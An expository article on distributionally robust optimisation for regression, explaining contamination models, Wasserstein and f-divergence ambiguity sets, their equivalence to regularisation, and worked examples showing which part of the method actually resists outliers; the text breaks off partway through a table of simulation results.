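# Distributionally robust optimisation as a defence against outliers in the training data of neural regression models

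## What is distributionally robust optimisation, and what counts as an outlier?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of fitting a model when the training data may not match the conditions in which the model will be used. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training sample. DRO minimises the expected error under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions close to that sample. Its early uses were in operations research, where the unknown distribution might describe next season's demand for a product. Machine learning researchers later took it up, and some have proposed it as a way to protect regression models, including neural networks, against training points that are wrong. It is not obvious that DRO should work for this purpose, because it guards against changes that come after training, whereas wrong points are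 already in the data when the model is trained.

### Regression and the choice of loss

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as a price or a blood pressure, from a list of inputs. Write x for the inputs, y for the true number (the target) and ŷ for the model's prediction. The residual t = y − ŷ is the prediction error. A loss function ℓ turns the residual into a cost, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, picks the model with the lowest average cost over the n training points:

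min over θ of (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

Here zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the i-th training point, and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts, which might be a few coefficients in a linear model or millions of weights in a neural network.

The usual choice is the squared loss, t². The absolute loss is |t|, and linear regression with this loss is called least absolute deviation (LAD) regression. The Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, combines the two. It is quadratic (t²/2) for residuals smaller in size than a threshold k, and linear (k|t| − k²/2) for larger ones.

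An example shows how much these losses differ. Suppose the model must predict the same constant for every input, and the targets are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 20, where the 20 is a typing error. If the constant is 0, the residuals equal the targets.

| Residual | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Huber loss (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
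| 20 | 400 | 20 | 38 |
| Bad point's share of the total | 98% | 77% | 88% |
| Best constant prediction | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |

The bad point makes up most of the total loss in every column, but only the squared loss lets it pull the prediction far from the other four values. This is because a point's pull on the fit depends on the slope of the loss, not its height. At a prediction of 0, the squared loss has a slope of size 40 at the bad point and 2 or 4 at the others. The absolute loss has a slope of size 1 everywhere, and the slope of this Huber loss never exceeds 2 in size. If the typing error were 200 instead of 20, the best prediction under the squared loss would go from 4 to 40, and the other two predictions would not change.

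Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted points that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. The squared loss here yields the sample mean. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the mean's breakdown point as 1/n, so one corrupted point out of n is enough to make the estimate arbitrarily bad.

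### Kinds of outlier

Outliers are common in practice. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, work mostly with medical records, where they trace outliers to clinical mistakes, missing entries, misconfigured equipment and physicians who interpret the same variable differently. They also plot a least-squares line that a few outliers have tilted away from the bulk of the data. The tilt makes later predictions less accurate and new outliers harder to recognise, because the line now passes closer to them.

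An outlier's effect depends on whether the error is in the target or the inputs. A label outlier has ordinary inputs and a wrong target, as when the price of a 100-square-metre flat is recorded with an extra zero. A leverage outlier has extreme inputs, as when a flat's floor area is entered as 10,000 square metres. In a linear model, a point's pull on a coefficient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the corresponding input. Under the absolute loss, the second flat therefore pulls on the floor-area coefficient a hundred times as hard as a 100-square-metre flat. Switching from the squared to the absolute loss caps the effect of a large residual but not that of a large input.

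How the error arose also matters. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, separate incidental perturbations, such as noise, measurement error and missing values, from adversarial ones, which an attacker designs to do the most harm. Incidental errors often differ in direction and partly cancel, but an attacker can make all the bad points favour the same wrong fit while keeping each one plausible enough to escape a simple check.

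Two standard models make these ideas exact. Both use a contaminated fraction, written η here (many papers write ε).

The older one is Huber's mixture model. The training data come from the distribution

(1 − η) · P + η · H

where P is the clean distribution and H is some foreign one. With η = 0.05, each training point has a 5% chance of coming from H. In Huber's original version P was a normal distribution and η a known constant, as Blanchet and colleagues recount. The formula is still in use: *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) adopts it with an arbitrary H for models that predict the time until an event. The mixture model lets an attacker add bad data to the population. It does not let the attacker look at the sample first, or take good points away.

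The replacement model lets an attacker both remove clean points and add fake ones. In the version that Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) give in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, the attacker inspects a clean sample of N points and replaces a fraction η of them with any points, where η is below one half. In a sample of 1,000 with η = 0.05, the attacker may replace the 50 most informative points with 50 coordinated fakes. One half is a natural limit because beyond it the fakes would outnumber the remaining real points and could form a consistent data set of their own. A defence that works under replacement is more useful than one that works only under a mixture, but it is also harder to find.

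Neither model suits data in which every point is slightly wrong, for instance because of rounding. For such data, some statisticians bound the average distance the points have moved, which is the Wasserstein distance defined below.

### The minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

DRO replaces the average in ERM with a worst case:

min over θ of [ max over Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ]

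P̂ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training point. Q is any distribution over possible data points z = (x, y). D measures how far Q is from P̂, and the radius r is the largest distance allowed, so the ambiguity set D(Q, P̂) ≤ r is a ball around the sample. E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] is the expected loss of the model θ if the data followed Q. For each candidate model, the inner maximum finds the distribution in the ball on which its expected loss is highest. The outer minimum then picks the model whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. At r = 0 the ball normally shrinks to the sample itself and the problem reduces to ERM.

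Researchers usually describe the inner maximum as the move of an adversary, an imaginary opponent who sees the finished model and then chooses Q. This adversary is different from an attacker who tampers with training data, although the literature often uses the same word for both.

Almost everything about the behaviour of DRO depends on D, since D settles what the adversary can do. There are two main families.

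### An adversary who moves points

If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. Suppose one distribution puts weight ½ on the value 0 and ½ on the value 10, and another puts ½ on 1 and ½ on 13. Moving the weight from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 13 gives an average distance of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, while moving it from 0 to 13 and from 10 to 1 gives an average of 11. The first plan is the best one, so the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is 2. The order-2 version takes the square root of the average squared distance, which is about 2.24 here, and so gives more weight to long moves.

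Wasserstein DRO uses this distance for D. The adversary can then move points by up to r on average, and can move some further than others. With order 1 and r = 2, it can shift every point by 2, or shift one point in a hundred by 200 and leave the rest alone. Blanchet and colleagues show that when r is small and the movement is spread over the sample, the adversary does best by pushing points in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. For many linear models, training against the worst case then reduces to ordinary training plus a penalty on the model's weights.

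In regression, a point consists of inputs and a target, so the user has to define a distance between such pairs. Li and colleagues set the distance between points with different targets to infinity, so the adversary can move only the inputs, though they note that a different distance would let targets move too. With targets fixed, every distribution in the ball has the same targets as the sample, in the same proportions. If some of those targets are wrong, the distribution of the clean data will usually lie outside the ball, however large r is.

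### An adversary who changes weights

The other family leaves the points where they are and alters how much each one counts. An f-divergence compares the new weight qᵢ of each training point with its old weight 1/n:

D(Q, P̂) = (1/n) · [f(n·q₁) + … + f(n·qₙ)]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that unchanged weights cost nothing. The choice f(s) = s log s gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. For a sample of two points, raising one weight from ½ to ¾ and lowering the other to ¼ costs ½ · (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 in χ²-divergence.

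That value is the same however far apart the two points are, since the formula contains no distances. The Wasserstein distance does depend on the gap: if the points sit at 0 and 10, the same change of weights moves a quarter of the mass a distance of 10, giving a Wasserstein distance of 2.5. Moving one point from 10 to 10.001 gives a Wasserstein distance close to zero but an infinite χ²- or Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it puts weight where the sample had none. A few f-divergences would remain finite under such a move, but Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that the literature often rules it out by definition. Chen and Paschalidis regard the restriction as a possible weakness, since future data will not consist of exact copies of the training points.

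Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a fixed worst share of the points, also belongs to this family. The absolute losses in the table are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 20. Their mean is 5.2, and their CVaR at a worst share of 40% is the mean of the two largest, (20 + 2)/2 = 11. In DRO terms, the adversary may raise the weight of any point from 1/5 to at most 1/2, and it maximises the weighted loss by putting 1/2 on the typing error and 1/2 on one of the points with loss 2.

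Here, "reweighting DRO" means any method of this kind. A smooth f-divergence shifts weight more gently than CVaR but in the same direction, from points with below-average loss to points with above-average loss. In the example, the typing error gains the most weight.

### Before and after training

Li and colleagues describe a sequence in which contamination, the source of outliers, turns a clean distribution into the one that produces the training data. A finite sample is then drawn from this contaminated distribution, and the trained model is applied to test data, which may have shifted away from the clean distribution. They and Blanchet and colleagues describe DRO as addressing problems that arise after contamination, from overfitting to a small sample or from a change in the population.

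This is why a defence against bad training data has to be tested on clean data. The model is meant to predict real cases, not typing errors. Scoring on contaminated data can even reverse the ranking of two models. In the example above, the squared loss led to a prediction of 4 and the Huber loss to 0.67. On all five values, including the typing error, the mean squared error is 66 with the squared loss and about 77 with the Huber loss, so the worse model gets the better score. On the four good values, the errors are 18.5 and about 2.9 respectively.

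The difference between the two stages is easy to miss because the terms are so similar. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that reach sound decisions in the presence of outliers, which is a first-stage problem. The optimisation tradition has a separate origin, usually traced to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. That information is correct but incomplete, and planning for the worst case is a way to deal with what is unknown. Ball-shaped ambiguity sets came into use from the 2000s on, and the name DRO stayed with this second line of work. Much of robust statistics looks for the most favourable reading of the data, whereas DRO takes the least favourable.

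There is still a reasonable argument for using distributionally robust optimisation against outliers. It relies on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a fraction η of the data is foreign, the contaminated distribution and the clean one are at most η apart by this measure. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, a ball of radius r = η around the contaminated distribution therefore contains the clean one, so a model with a low worst-case loss over the ball must also have a low loss on clean data. This bound is correct but may be loose, because the ball also contains distributions that give the foreign points more weight than they had in the sample, and a model that must do well on those distributions has to fit the foreign points to some extent.

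## How does the worst case become a penalty on the model's weights?

In linear regression, the inner maximum of Wasserstein DRO has a short formula, even though it runs over infinitely many distributions. It equals the average training loss plus r times a measure of the size of the model's coefficients. Statisticians call adding such a penalty regularisation, and they used it long before DRO to keep models from fitting the noise in small samples. Training a linear model against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is therefore often the same as training it with a familiar penalty, for which DRO provides a new justification.

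### The effect of moving a point

A linear model predicts ŷ = β·x, where β is the list of coefficients and β·x means β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on. The absolute loss is the size of the residual, |y − β·x|. If the adversary moves a training point from (x, y) to (x + u, y + v), the residual changes by v − β·u, so the loss rises by at most |v − β·u|.

How large this can be for a move of distance d depends on how we measure distance. Let ‖·‖ be a norm, meaning a rule for the length of a vector, so that ‖(u, v)‖ = d. Every norm has a dual norm, which is the largest product a vector w can have with a vector of length at most 1:

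‖w‖∗ = max of w·s over all s with ‖s‖ ≤ 1

v − β·u is the inner product of (−β, 1) and (u, v), so its size is at most d · ‖(−β, 1)‖∗. The growth rate of the loss, meaning the most it can rise per unit of distance, is therefore ‖(−β, 1)‖∗.

In an order-1 ball the adversary may move the points by r on average, so the average loss can rise by at most r · ‖(−β, 1)‖∗. The adversary can also reach this limit. It finds the direction s that gives the maximum in the definition of the dual norm, then moves each point by r along s if its residual is positive and by r the opposite way if it is negative. Every residual then moves away from zero at the full rate. The worst case is therefore

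max over Q of E_Q|y − β·x| = (1/n) · [|y₁ − β·x₁| + … + |yₙ − β·xₙ|] + r · ‖(−β, 1)‖∗

*A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2017) uses this formula as the basis of a robust regression method, developed to find patients who had received unusually high radiation doses in CT scans. The formula turns the problem of choosing the model that minimises the worst case over distributions into a single convex minimisation, which standard software solves quickly. The penalty excludes any intercept, because moving a data point does not change a constant.

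The adversary does equally well by using the whole budget to move one point by n · r, because the absolute loss grows at the same rate whatever the size of the residual.

### A price instead of a budget

A more general route to the same formula is strong duality, which also works for losses that have no such simple answer. For a ball of order p, it states that

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ·rᵖ + average over i of max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ·‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ] }

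Suppose the adversary has no budget, but a penalty of λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ is subtracted from the loss when it moves zᵢ to z. A plan that respects the old budget has an expected penalty of at most λrᵖ, so its expected loss is at most λrᵖ plus the largest expected loss, after subtracting the penalty, that any plan can achieve. Every λ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. By strong duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case.

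With the absolute loss and p = 1, the bound is lowest when λ equals the growth rate. If λ is below the growth rate, the adversary gains more the further it moves a point, so the bound is infinite. If λ is at or above the growth rate, the adversary gains nothing by moving a point. The inner maximum is then the loss at the original point, and the bound is the average training loss plus λ·r. This increases with λ, so we set λ to the growth rate, which gives the formula above.

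Duality replaces a search over all distributions with a search over a single number and a separate maximisation for each training point. It also shows what a worst-case distribution can look like. Chen and Paschalidis note in their 2020 monograph that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most n + 1 points, where n is the number of training points. In that distribution, each training point moves to a single new place, except that one of them may split in two.

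### When the formula is exact

The upper bound holds for any model whose loss has a finite growth rate. Kuhn and colleagues prove that it equals the worst case when the loss is convex in the data point and the adversary may put points anywhere. Real data often do not meet the second condition, since a floor area cannot be negative and a yes-or-no input has only two values. Restricting the adversary to possible values may make the true worst case lower than the bound. Minimising the bound is still safe, but it guards against some distributions that could never occur.

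Convexity of the loss is sufficient, but not always necessary, for the worst case to equal a penalised loss. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives a common framework for deciding when the two are equal, and applies it to piecewise linear regression losses, including those that are flat for residuals smaller than some threshold. Moving a point a short distance within the flat zone does not increase its loss, so the proof moves it far enough for the steep part of the loss to outweigh the flat part.

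The Huber loss has a similar feature. Its growth rate is k · ‖(−β, 1)‖∗, but the loss only rises at that rate once the residual passes the threshold k. If all the residuals are below k, the adversary does best by moving a tiny share of the probability mass a very long way, and it can always do slightly better by moving a smaller share further. Kuhn and colleagues point out that for convex losses the worst case is usually a limit like this, which no single distribution reaches. The formula can be exact even though the distributions behind it are wildly unrealistic, so the worst case is not a forecast of how the data might change.

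### How the choice of distance sets the penalty

The norm that measures how far a point has moved, often called the ground norm, determines the penalty through its dual. For a model with two inputs whose coefficients are 3 and 4, the growth rates under three common norms are as follows.

| Distance a point has moved | Resulting penalty | Growth rate if targets can move | Growth rate if only inputs can move |
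|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | ℓ2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | √26 ≈ 5.1 | 5 |
| Largest change in any coordinate | ℓ1 norm (sum of sizes) | 8 | 7 |
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | Largest size | 4 | 4 |

If distance is measured by the largest change to any input, the adversary can change every input by d, and the effects of all the coefficients add up. If distance is the sum of the changes, the adversary does best to change only the input with the largest coefficient. If distance is Euclidean, it does best to change each input in proportion to its coefficient.

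An ℓ1 penalty tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, which gives a model that uses few inputs, while an ℓ2 penalty tends to shrink all the coefficients together. Under the robust reading, a belief about how errors in the inputs arise is a reason to prefer one penalty over the other. If every input may be off by a similar amount at the same time, the largest-change distance is the natural choice, and it leads to the ℓ1 penalty.

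The units of the inputs also matter, because an error of one is far more serious in a flat's number of rooms than in its floor area in square metres. Chen and Paschalidis handle this with a weighted Euclidean distance, which counts a change to some inputs as larger than the same change to others. The penalty uses the inverse of these weights, so it penalises the coefficient of a heavily weighted input only lightly.

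### The cost of changing a target

The last column of the table assumes an infinite cost for changing a target, as Li and colleagues do. The objective is then

(1/n) · [|y₁ − β·x₁| + … + |yₙ − β·xₙ|] + r · ‖β‖∗

This is ordinary regularised LAD regression. More generally, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) prove in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* that classical regularised models for regression and classification are the limit of Wasserstein DRO as the transport cost of changing a target goes to infinity. On this reading, a standard penalty protects against errors in the inputs but treats every recorded target as correct, which is an awkward assumption when the targets may contain outliers.

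A natural response is to give target changes a finite weight κ, so that moving a point by (u, v) counts as a distance of ‖u‖ + κ·|v|. The penalty is then r times the larger of ‖β‖∗ and 1/κ. While ‖β‖∗ is below 1/κ, the adversary does the most damage by changing targets. This damage is the same for every model, so the penalty doesn't favour one β over another. The penalty pushes the coefficients down only when ‖β‖∗ exceeds 1/κ. For a given r, lowering κ therefore weakens the pressure on the coefficients.

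Letting the adversary change the targets also has a limited effect under the other norms. With the largest-change distance, ‖(−β, 1)‖∗ is ‖β‖∗ + 1. The extra 1 only adds a constant r to the objective, so the fitted model is the same as when the adversary cannot change the targets. The ambiguity set is larger, perhaps enough to contain the clean distribution, and the guaranteed loss is higher by r. With Euclidean distance, the penalty becomes r·√(‖β‖² + 1), which does alter the fit, mostly by penalising small coefficients more gently.

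### Why squared loss needs a different ball

None of this works for the squared loss in an order-1 ball, because the squared loss has no finite growth rate. Suppose the earlier model with coefficients 3 and 4 fits every point perfectly, with Euclidean distance, fixed targets and r = 0.1. If the adversary moves every point by 0.1, the residuals become 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. If it instead moves 1% of the mass by 10, which uses the same budget, the residuals of the moved points become 50 and the mean squared error is 25. Moving 0.01% by 1,000 raises the error to 2,500, and it can grow without limit. Every model that uses its inputs therefore has an infinite worst case, so the objective gives no way to rank them.

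The order-2 distance fixes this by counting the square of how far each point moves. The adversary can now move either all of the mass by 0.1 or 1% of it by 1, and the mean squared error is 0.25 in both cases. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that the worst case under squared loss is infinite for every order below 2.

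For order 2 the worst case again has a closed form. Write aᵢ for the size of the i-th residual and tᵢ for the distance the adversary moves the i-th input. The best direction raises the residual to aᵢ + tᵢ·‖β‖∗, and the budget requires the average of tᵢ² to be at most r². Expanding the square, the new mean squared error is

average of aᵢ² + 2·‖β‖∗ · (average of aᵢtᵢ) + ‖β‖∗² · (average of tᵢ²)

Let A be the root mean squared error on the training sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of aᵢtᵢ is at most A·r, and the last average is at most r². The total is therefore at most A² + 2·A·r·‖β‖∗ + r²·‖β‖∗², which is a perfect square:

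worst-case mean squared error = (A + r · ‖β‖∗)²

The adversary reaches this value by setting tᵢ = r·aᵢ/A, which moves each point in proportion to its residual. With r = 1 and residuals of sizes 2, 1, 1, 2 and 20, as in the typing-error example, it moves the last point by 2.2 and each of the others by less than 0.23. Under the absolute loss, the adversary gained no advantage by moving points with larger residuals further.

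Squaring does not change which model is best, so we can minimise A + r·‖β‖∗ instead. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) showed in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* that, with the largest-change distance, this is the square-root Lasso. The Lasso is least-squares regression with an ℓ1 penalty, and the square-root version takes the root of the mean squared error before adding the penalty. Their radius limits the squared distance, so the penalty weight in their formula is the square root of their radius.

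The order of the ball matters only because the squared loss grows so steeply. For the absolute loss, every order from 1 upwards gives the same penalty. The higher-order balls lie inside the order-1 ball, so they cannot produce a larger increase, and moving every point by exactly r is allowed in all of them and produces the full increase. Chen and Paschalidis choose order 1, arguing that a higher order would make the growth rate zero and reduce the problem to ordinary training. This seems to be a mistake. At order 2, the optimal multiplier in the duality formula depends on r, and the resulting penalty is still r·‖(−β, 1)‖∗.

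Kuhn and colleagues approximate the worst case for smooth losses in general. In a ball of order 2 with small r, it is close to the average training loss plus r times the root mean square size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data point. For linear regression with squared loss and fixed targets, this extra term is 2·A·r·‖β‖∗, the middle term of the expansion above. The approximation matters more for models without a closed form, such as neural networks.

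### From square-root Lasso to adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs perturbed to raise its loss. When each input may move by at most r, the objective for linear regression with squared loss is the average of (aᵢ + r·‖β‖∗)². This closely resembles the order-2 problem, except that the same limit r applies to every point.

Stefansson and colleagues show that the two methods are the ends of one family. With fixed targets and a ball of any order p from 2 to infinity, the worst-case squared loss is the largest possible average of (aᵢ + tᵢ·‖β‖∗)² when the average of tᵢᵖ is at most rᵖ. At p = 2 this gives the square-root Lasso. As p grows, the constraint restricts long moves more tightly, until at p = ∞ no point may move further than r and the objective is that of adversarial training. For the residuals 2, 1, 1, 2 and 20 with r = 1 and ‖β‖∗ = 1, the worst-case mean squared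 error is about 101 at p = 2 and 93.4 at p = ∞. The error is larger at p = 2 because the adversary can concentrate most of the allowed movement on the point with the largest residual.

The same paper gives error rates for the whole family. It assumes that the targets come from a true linear model plus noise, and measures the average squared difference between the fitted predictions and the noise-free targets at the training inputs. With Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, this error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so a hundred times as much data makes the bound about ten times smaller. This guarantee requires the radius r to shrink at the same rate. It must equal a large enough constant times √(log(m/γ)/n), where m is the number of inputs and γ sets the probability that the guarantee fails.

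The bound can shrink at the faster rate of 1/n, so that the same increase makes it about a hundred times smaller, but only under further conditions. The distance must be the largest-change distance, only some of the true coefficients may differ from zero, and the inputs must satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, this condition means the inputs are not so correlated that a few coefficients can change substantially while the predictions barely change. Simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞ agree with the theory. With ten independent inputs, five of which mattered, the error fell like 1/n, and with two correlated inputs it fell like 1/√n. The order made little difference to either rate.

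The required radius does not depend on how noisy the targets are. Statisticians already knew this for the square-root Lasso and for adversarial training, and it holds across the family. This is convenient because the noise level is rarely known in advance, but it does not imply resistance to outliers. The rates assume Gaussian noise, and the bound behind them scales with the overall size of the noise, so a single enormous label error would make the bound uninformative.

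Stefansson and colleagues also show that the best model sets every coefficient to zero when the radius r is above a threshold that can be calculated from the data. They find that when there are more inputs than training points and the inputs are not redundant, a small enough r gives the model with the smallest ‖β‖∗ among all those that pass exactly through every training point. This model fits any wrong targets exactly too, even though it solves a robust problem with r above zero.

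### What the robust reading adds

The link between robustness and penalties is older than Wasserstein DRO. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trace it to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who showed in 1997 that making least-squares regression robust to bounded changes in the data is equivalent to a form of regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor later showed something similar for the Lasso. In both cases the adversary changes the data within fixed limits, without reference to probability.

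Using distributions instead gives the penalty weight a statistical meaning. In ordinary regularisation, users tune the weight by cross-validation, which means fitting the model many times and checking each version on data held back from training. In Wasserstein DRO, the weight is a distance in the units of the data, so users can set it by estimating how far the sample is likely to be from the distribution of interest. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy set the weight of the square-root Lasso this way, and it performed about as well as cross-validation on simulated and real data. The robust formulation also makes hidden assumptions explicit, such as the infinite cost of changing a target, and bounds the loss under every distribution in the ball.

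Deriving the penalty from a worst case does not change the fitted model. Two people who minimise the same objective, one because of a worst-case argument and the other because penalties tend to help, get the same coefficients and the same errors on new data. Chen and Paschalidis acknowledge that their method coincides with regularised LAD apart from the 1 in (−β, 1), though they also describe the penalty as reflecting how reliable the contaminated sample is. That is true only to the extent that the user picks r with contamination in mind. For a given r and β, the penalty r·‖(−β, 1)‖∗ is the same whether the contaminated fraction η is zero or 40%, because no training point appears in it. A contaminated point enters the objective only through the average training loss, where it has the same weight and the same absolute loss as it would in ERM.

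## Which part of the method resists a bad data point?

When Wasserstein DRO with the absolute loss resists a wrong target, the resistance comes from the loss, because ordinary training with the same loss would resist it too. The penalty that DRO adds shrinks the coefficients, which can reduce the effect of a leverage outlier but recovers the correct fit only by chance.

Chen and Paschalidis, who invented the method, explain its resistance differently. *A Robust Learning Approach for Regression Models Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), the journal version of their 2017 paper, argues that a Wasserstein ball of the right size contains the clean distribution and excludes the one that produces the outliers. They are right about what the ball contains, but a model fitted using such a ball can still be badly wrong.

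### A ball that contains the clean distribution

The argument uses the mixture model (1 − η)P + ηH, where P is the clean distribution and H is the foreign one. Let W be the order-1 Wasserstein distance between P and H. Moving a fraction η of P's mass onto H turns P into the mixture, so P is at most η·W from the mixture. By the same reasoning, H is at most (1 − η)·W from it. These bounds add up to W, and by the triangle inequality the distances themselves add up to at least W, so both bounds are exact.

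Chen and Paschalidis state in their 2020 monograph that H is (1 − η)/η times as far from the mixture as P is, which is four times as far at η = 0.2. Any radius between η·W and (1 − η)·W therefore gives a ball around the mixture that contains P but not H.

They illustrate the point with one-dimensional data. The clean distribution puts equal weight on ten values from 0.1 to 1, and the outlying one puts half its weight on 1 and half on 2. They draw 100 values from the mixture and measure the sample's distance from each distribution. The clean distribution is closer whenever η is below one half, and the difference between the two distances grows as η falls. Here W is 0.95, so at η = 0.2 the clean distribution is 0.19 from the mixture and the outlying one is 0.76 from it. A ball of radius 0.5 around the mixture would therefore contain the clean distribution but not the outlying one.

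However, the DRO objective depends only on the worst distribution in the ball, which need not be the clean one. The 2018 abstract describes a family of distributions "some of which assign very low probabilities to the outliers", but, like the total variation ball described earlier, this ball also contains distributions with more outliers than the sample. A mixture with a share w of outliers lies at a distance |w − η|·W from the training mixture, so a ball just large enough to reach w = 0 also reaches w = 2η. In the illustration, a radius of 0.19 includes mixtures with no outliers and with 40% outliers. If the outliers have the higher loss, the adversary chooses the mixture with 40% over the clean one.

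The advice on how to set r also conflicts with the need to keep the clean distribution inside the ball. Chen and Paschalidis suggest shrinking r in proportion to 1/n^(1/m) as the sample size n grows, where m is the number of inputs plus one, because a larger sample lies closer to the distribution it came from. With contaminated data, that distribution is the mixture, which stays at a distance of η·W from the clean one however large n is. If r keeps shrinking, the clean distribution will eventually fall outside the ball.

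### One slope and ten points

A small example separates the effect of the loss from that of the penalty. Suppose the model is ŷ = βx, with no intercept. Nine training points have x = 1 and y = 2, so the right slope is 2, and only the tenth point varies. If the adversary can move inputs but not targets, the objective is

(1/10) · [|y₁ − βx₁| + … + |y₁₀ − βx₁₀|] + r·|β|

Each loss can be written as |x| · |y/x − β|, where y/x is the slope that would fit the point exactly and |x| is the point's weight. Multiplied by ten, the penalty is 10r · |0 − β|, so it acts like an extra data point with slope 0 and weight 10r. The fitted slope is the weighted median of all these slopes, meaning the value with no more than half of the total weight on either side.

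Suppose the tenth point is a label outlier at (1, 100). Least squares gives a slope of 11.8, the average of the ten targets. The absolute loss gives a weighted median of the slopes, with a total weight of 9 at slope 2 and the outlier's weight of 1 at slope 100. That median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the bad target were a million. It is 2 even at r = 0, so the ambiguity set contributes nothing to this result.

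If the tenth point is now at (20, −20), this leverage outlier counts for 20 at slope −1, more than the nine good points together, so the absolute loss gives a slope of −1. Raising r adds to the count at slope 0. The fit stays at −1 while 20 exceeds 9 + 10r, or r is below 1.1, and then jumps to 0. It never reaches 2, because 9 would have to exceed 20 + 10r. The penalty reduces the error on each clean point from 3 to 2, but the model's prediction no longer depends on its input.

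Trimming one point gives a slope of exactly 2, because the other nine points then fit perfectly. But the trimming has to compare the fits that result from removing different points. If it starts from the slope of −1, the outlier has a residual of zero and the clean points have residuals of 3, so dropping the point with the largest residual removes a clean one.

A penalty strong enough to overcome the outlier also harms the fit when there is no outlier. If all ten points are clean, their combined weight at slope 2 is 10, and any r above 1 gives a slope of 0. The table also includes a leverage outlier at (20, 200), whose own slope is 10.

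| Tenth point | Least squares | Absolute loss, r below 1 | Absolute loss, r = 1.5 | One point trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), clean | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 100), label outlier | 11.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (20, −20), leverage outlier | −0.93 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (20, 200), leverage outlier | 9.82 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row the penalty does recover the true slope, for any r between 1.1 and 2.9. The outlier had pushed the slope too high, and shrinking it towards zero brought it back to 2, where the nine clean points held it. A penalty can correct a coefficient that an outlier has inflated, but not one that the outlier has made too small or whose sign it has reversed.

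An attacker can also defeat any fixed r by choosing a more extreme input. At r = 1.5, a tenth point at (25, −25) restores the slope of −1, because 25 exceeds 9 + 15. One point chosen this way can give the model any slope, so the breakdown point is still 1/n. Chen and Paschalidis acknowledge that neither LAD nor M-estimation (which includes fitting with the Huber loss) resists large deviations in the inputs.

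The example can also test the claim about the ball. With fixed targets, the clean distribution is infinitely far from a sample that contains a target of −20, so the adversary must be able to move targets too. Chen and Paschalidis mainly use this version with Euclidean distance, which gives a penalty of r·√(β² + 1). The outlier at (20, −20) lies 29.1 from the clean points at (1, 2), so the clean distribution is 2.9 from the sample and the outlying one is 26.2 from it. Every radius between these values meets both of Chen and Paschalidis's conditions but gives a negative slope, from −0.41 at the smallest radius to −0.04 at the largest. At r = 2.9, the worst-case loss is about 6.5 for the slope of −0.41 and 12.5 for the correct slope of 2. Because the ball contains the clean distribution, the chosen model's loss on clean data can be no higher than 6.5 (it is about 2.4), but the model need not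 be the best one for clean data.

### Simulations with 30% outliers

Chen and Paschalidis test the method on simulated data with 20 inputs. Each training set has 100 points, and each point has a 30% chance of being an outlier. They test on 60 clean points and average the results over ten data sets. They vary the correlation between inputs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true predictions divided by that of the noise) from 0.05 to 2.

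They compare eight methods. Two are versions of Wasserstein DRO, one using Euclidean distance and the other the largest-change distance. Two are LAD with an ℓ1 or an ℓ2 penalty on β alone. Three use squared loss: the Lasso, ridge regression (which penalises the sum of squared coefficients) and the elastic net (which combines both penalties). The eighth is M-estimation. They choose the strength of each penalty by the median absolute error on held-back training data, because those data contain outliers and the median is less sensitive to them.

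There are four settings, in which σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| True coefficients | Inputs of the outliers | Targets of the outliers | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | About 5 higher | 5σ too high | Euclidean Wasserstein |
| All 0.5 | About 5 higher | Correct for those inputs | Elastic net and ridge, with Euclidean Wasserstein comparable |
| Four small ones, the rest 0 | Slightly more spread out | 5σ too high | Largest-change Wasserstein and ℓ1 LAD |
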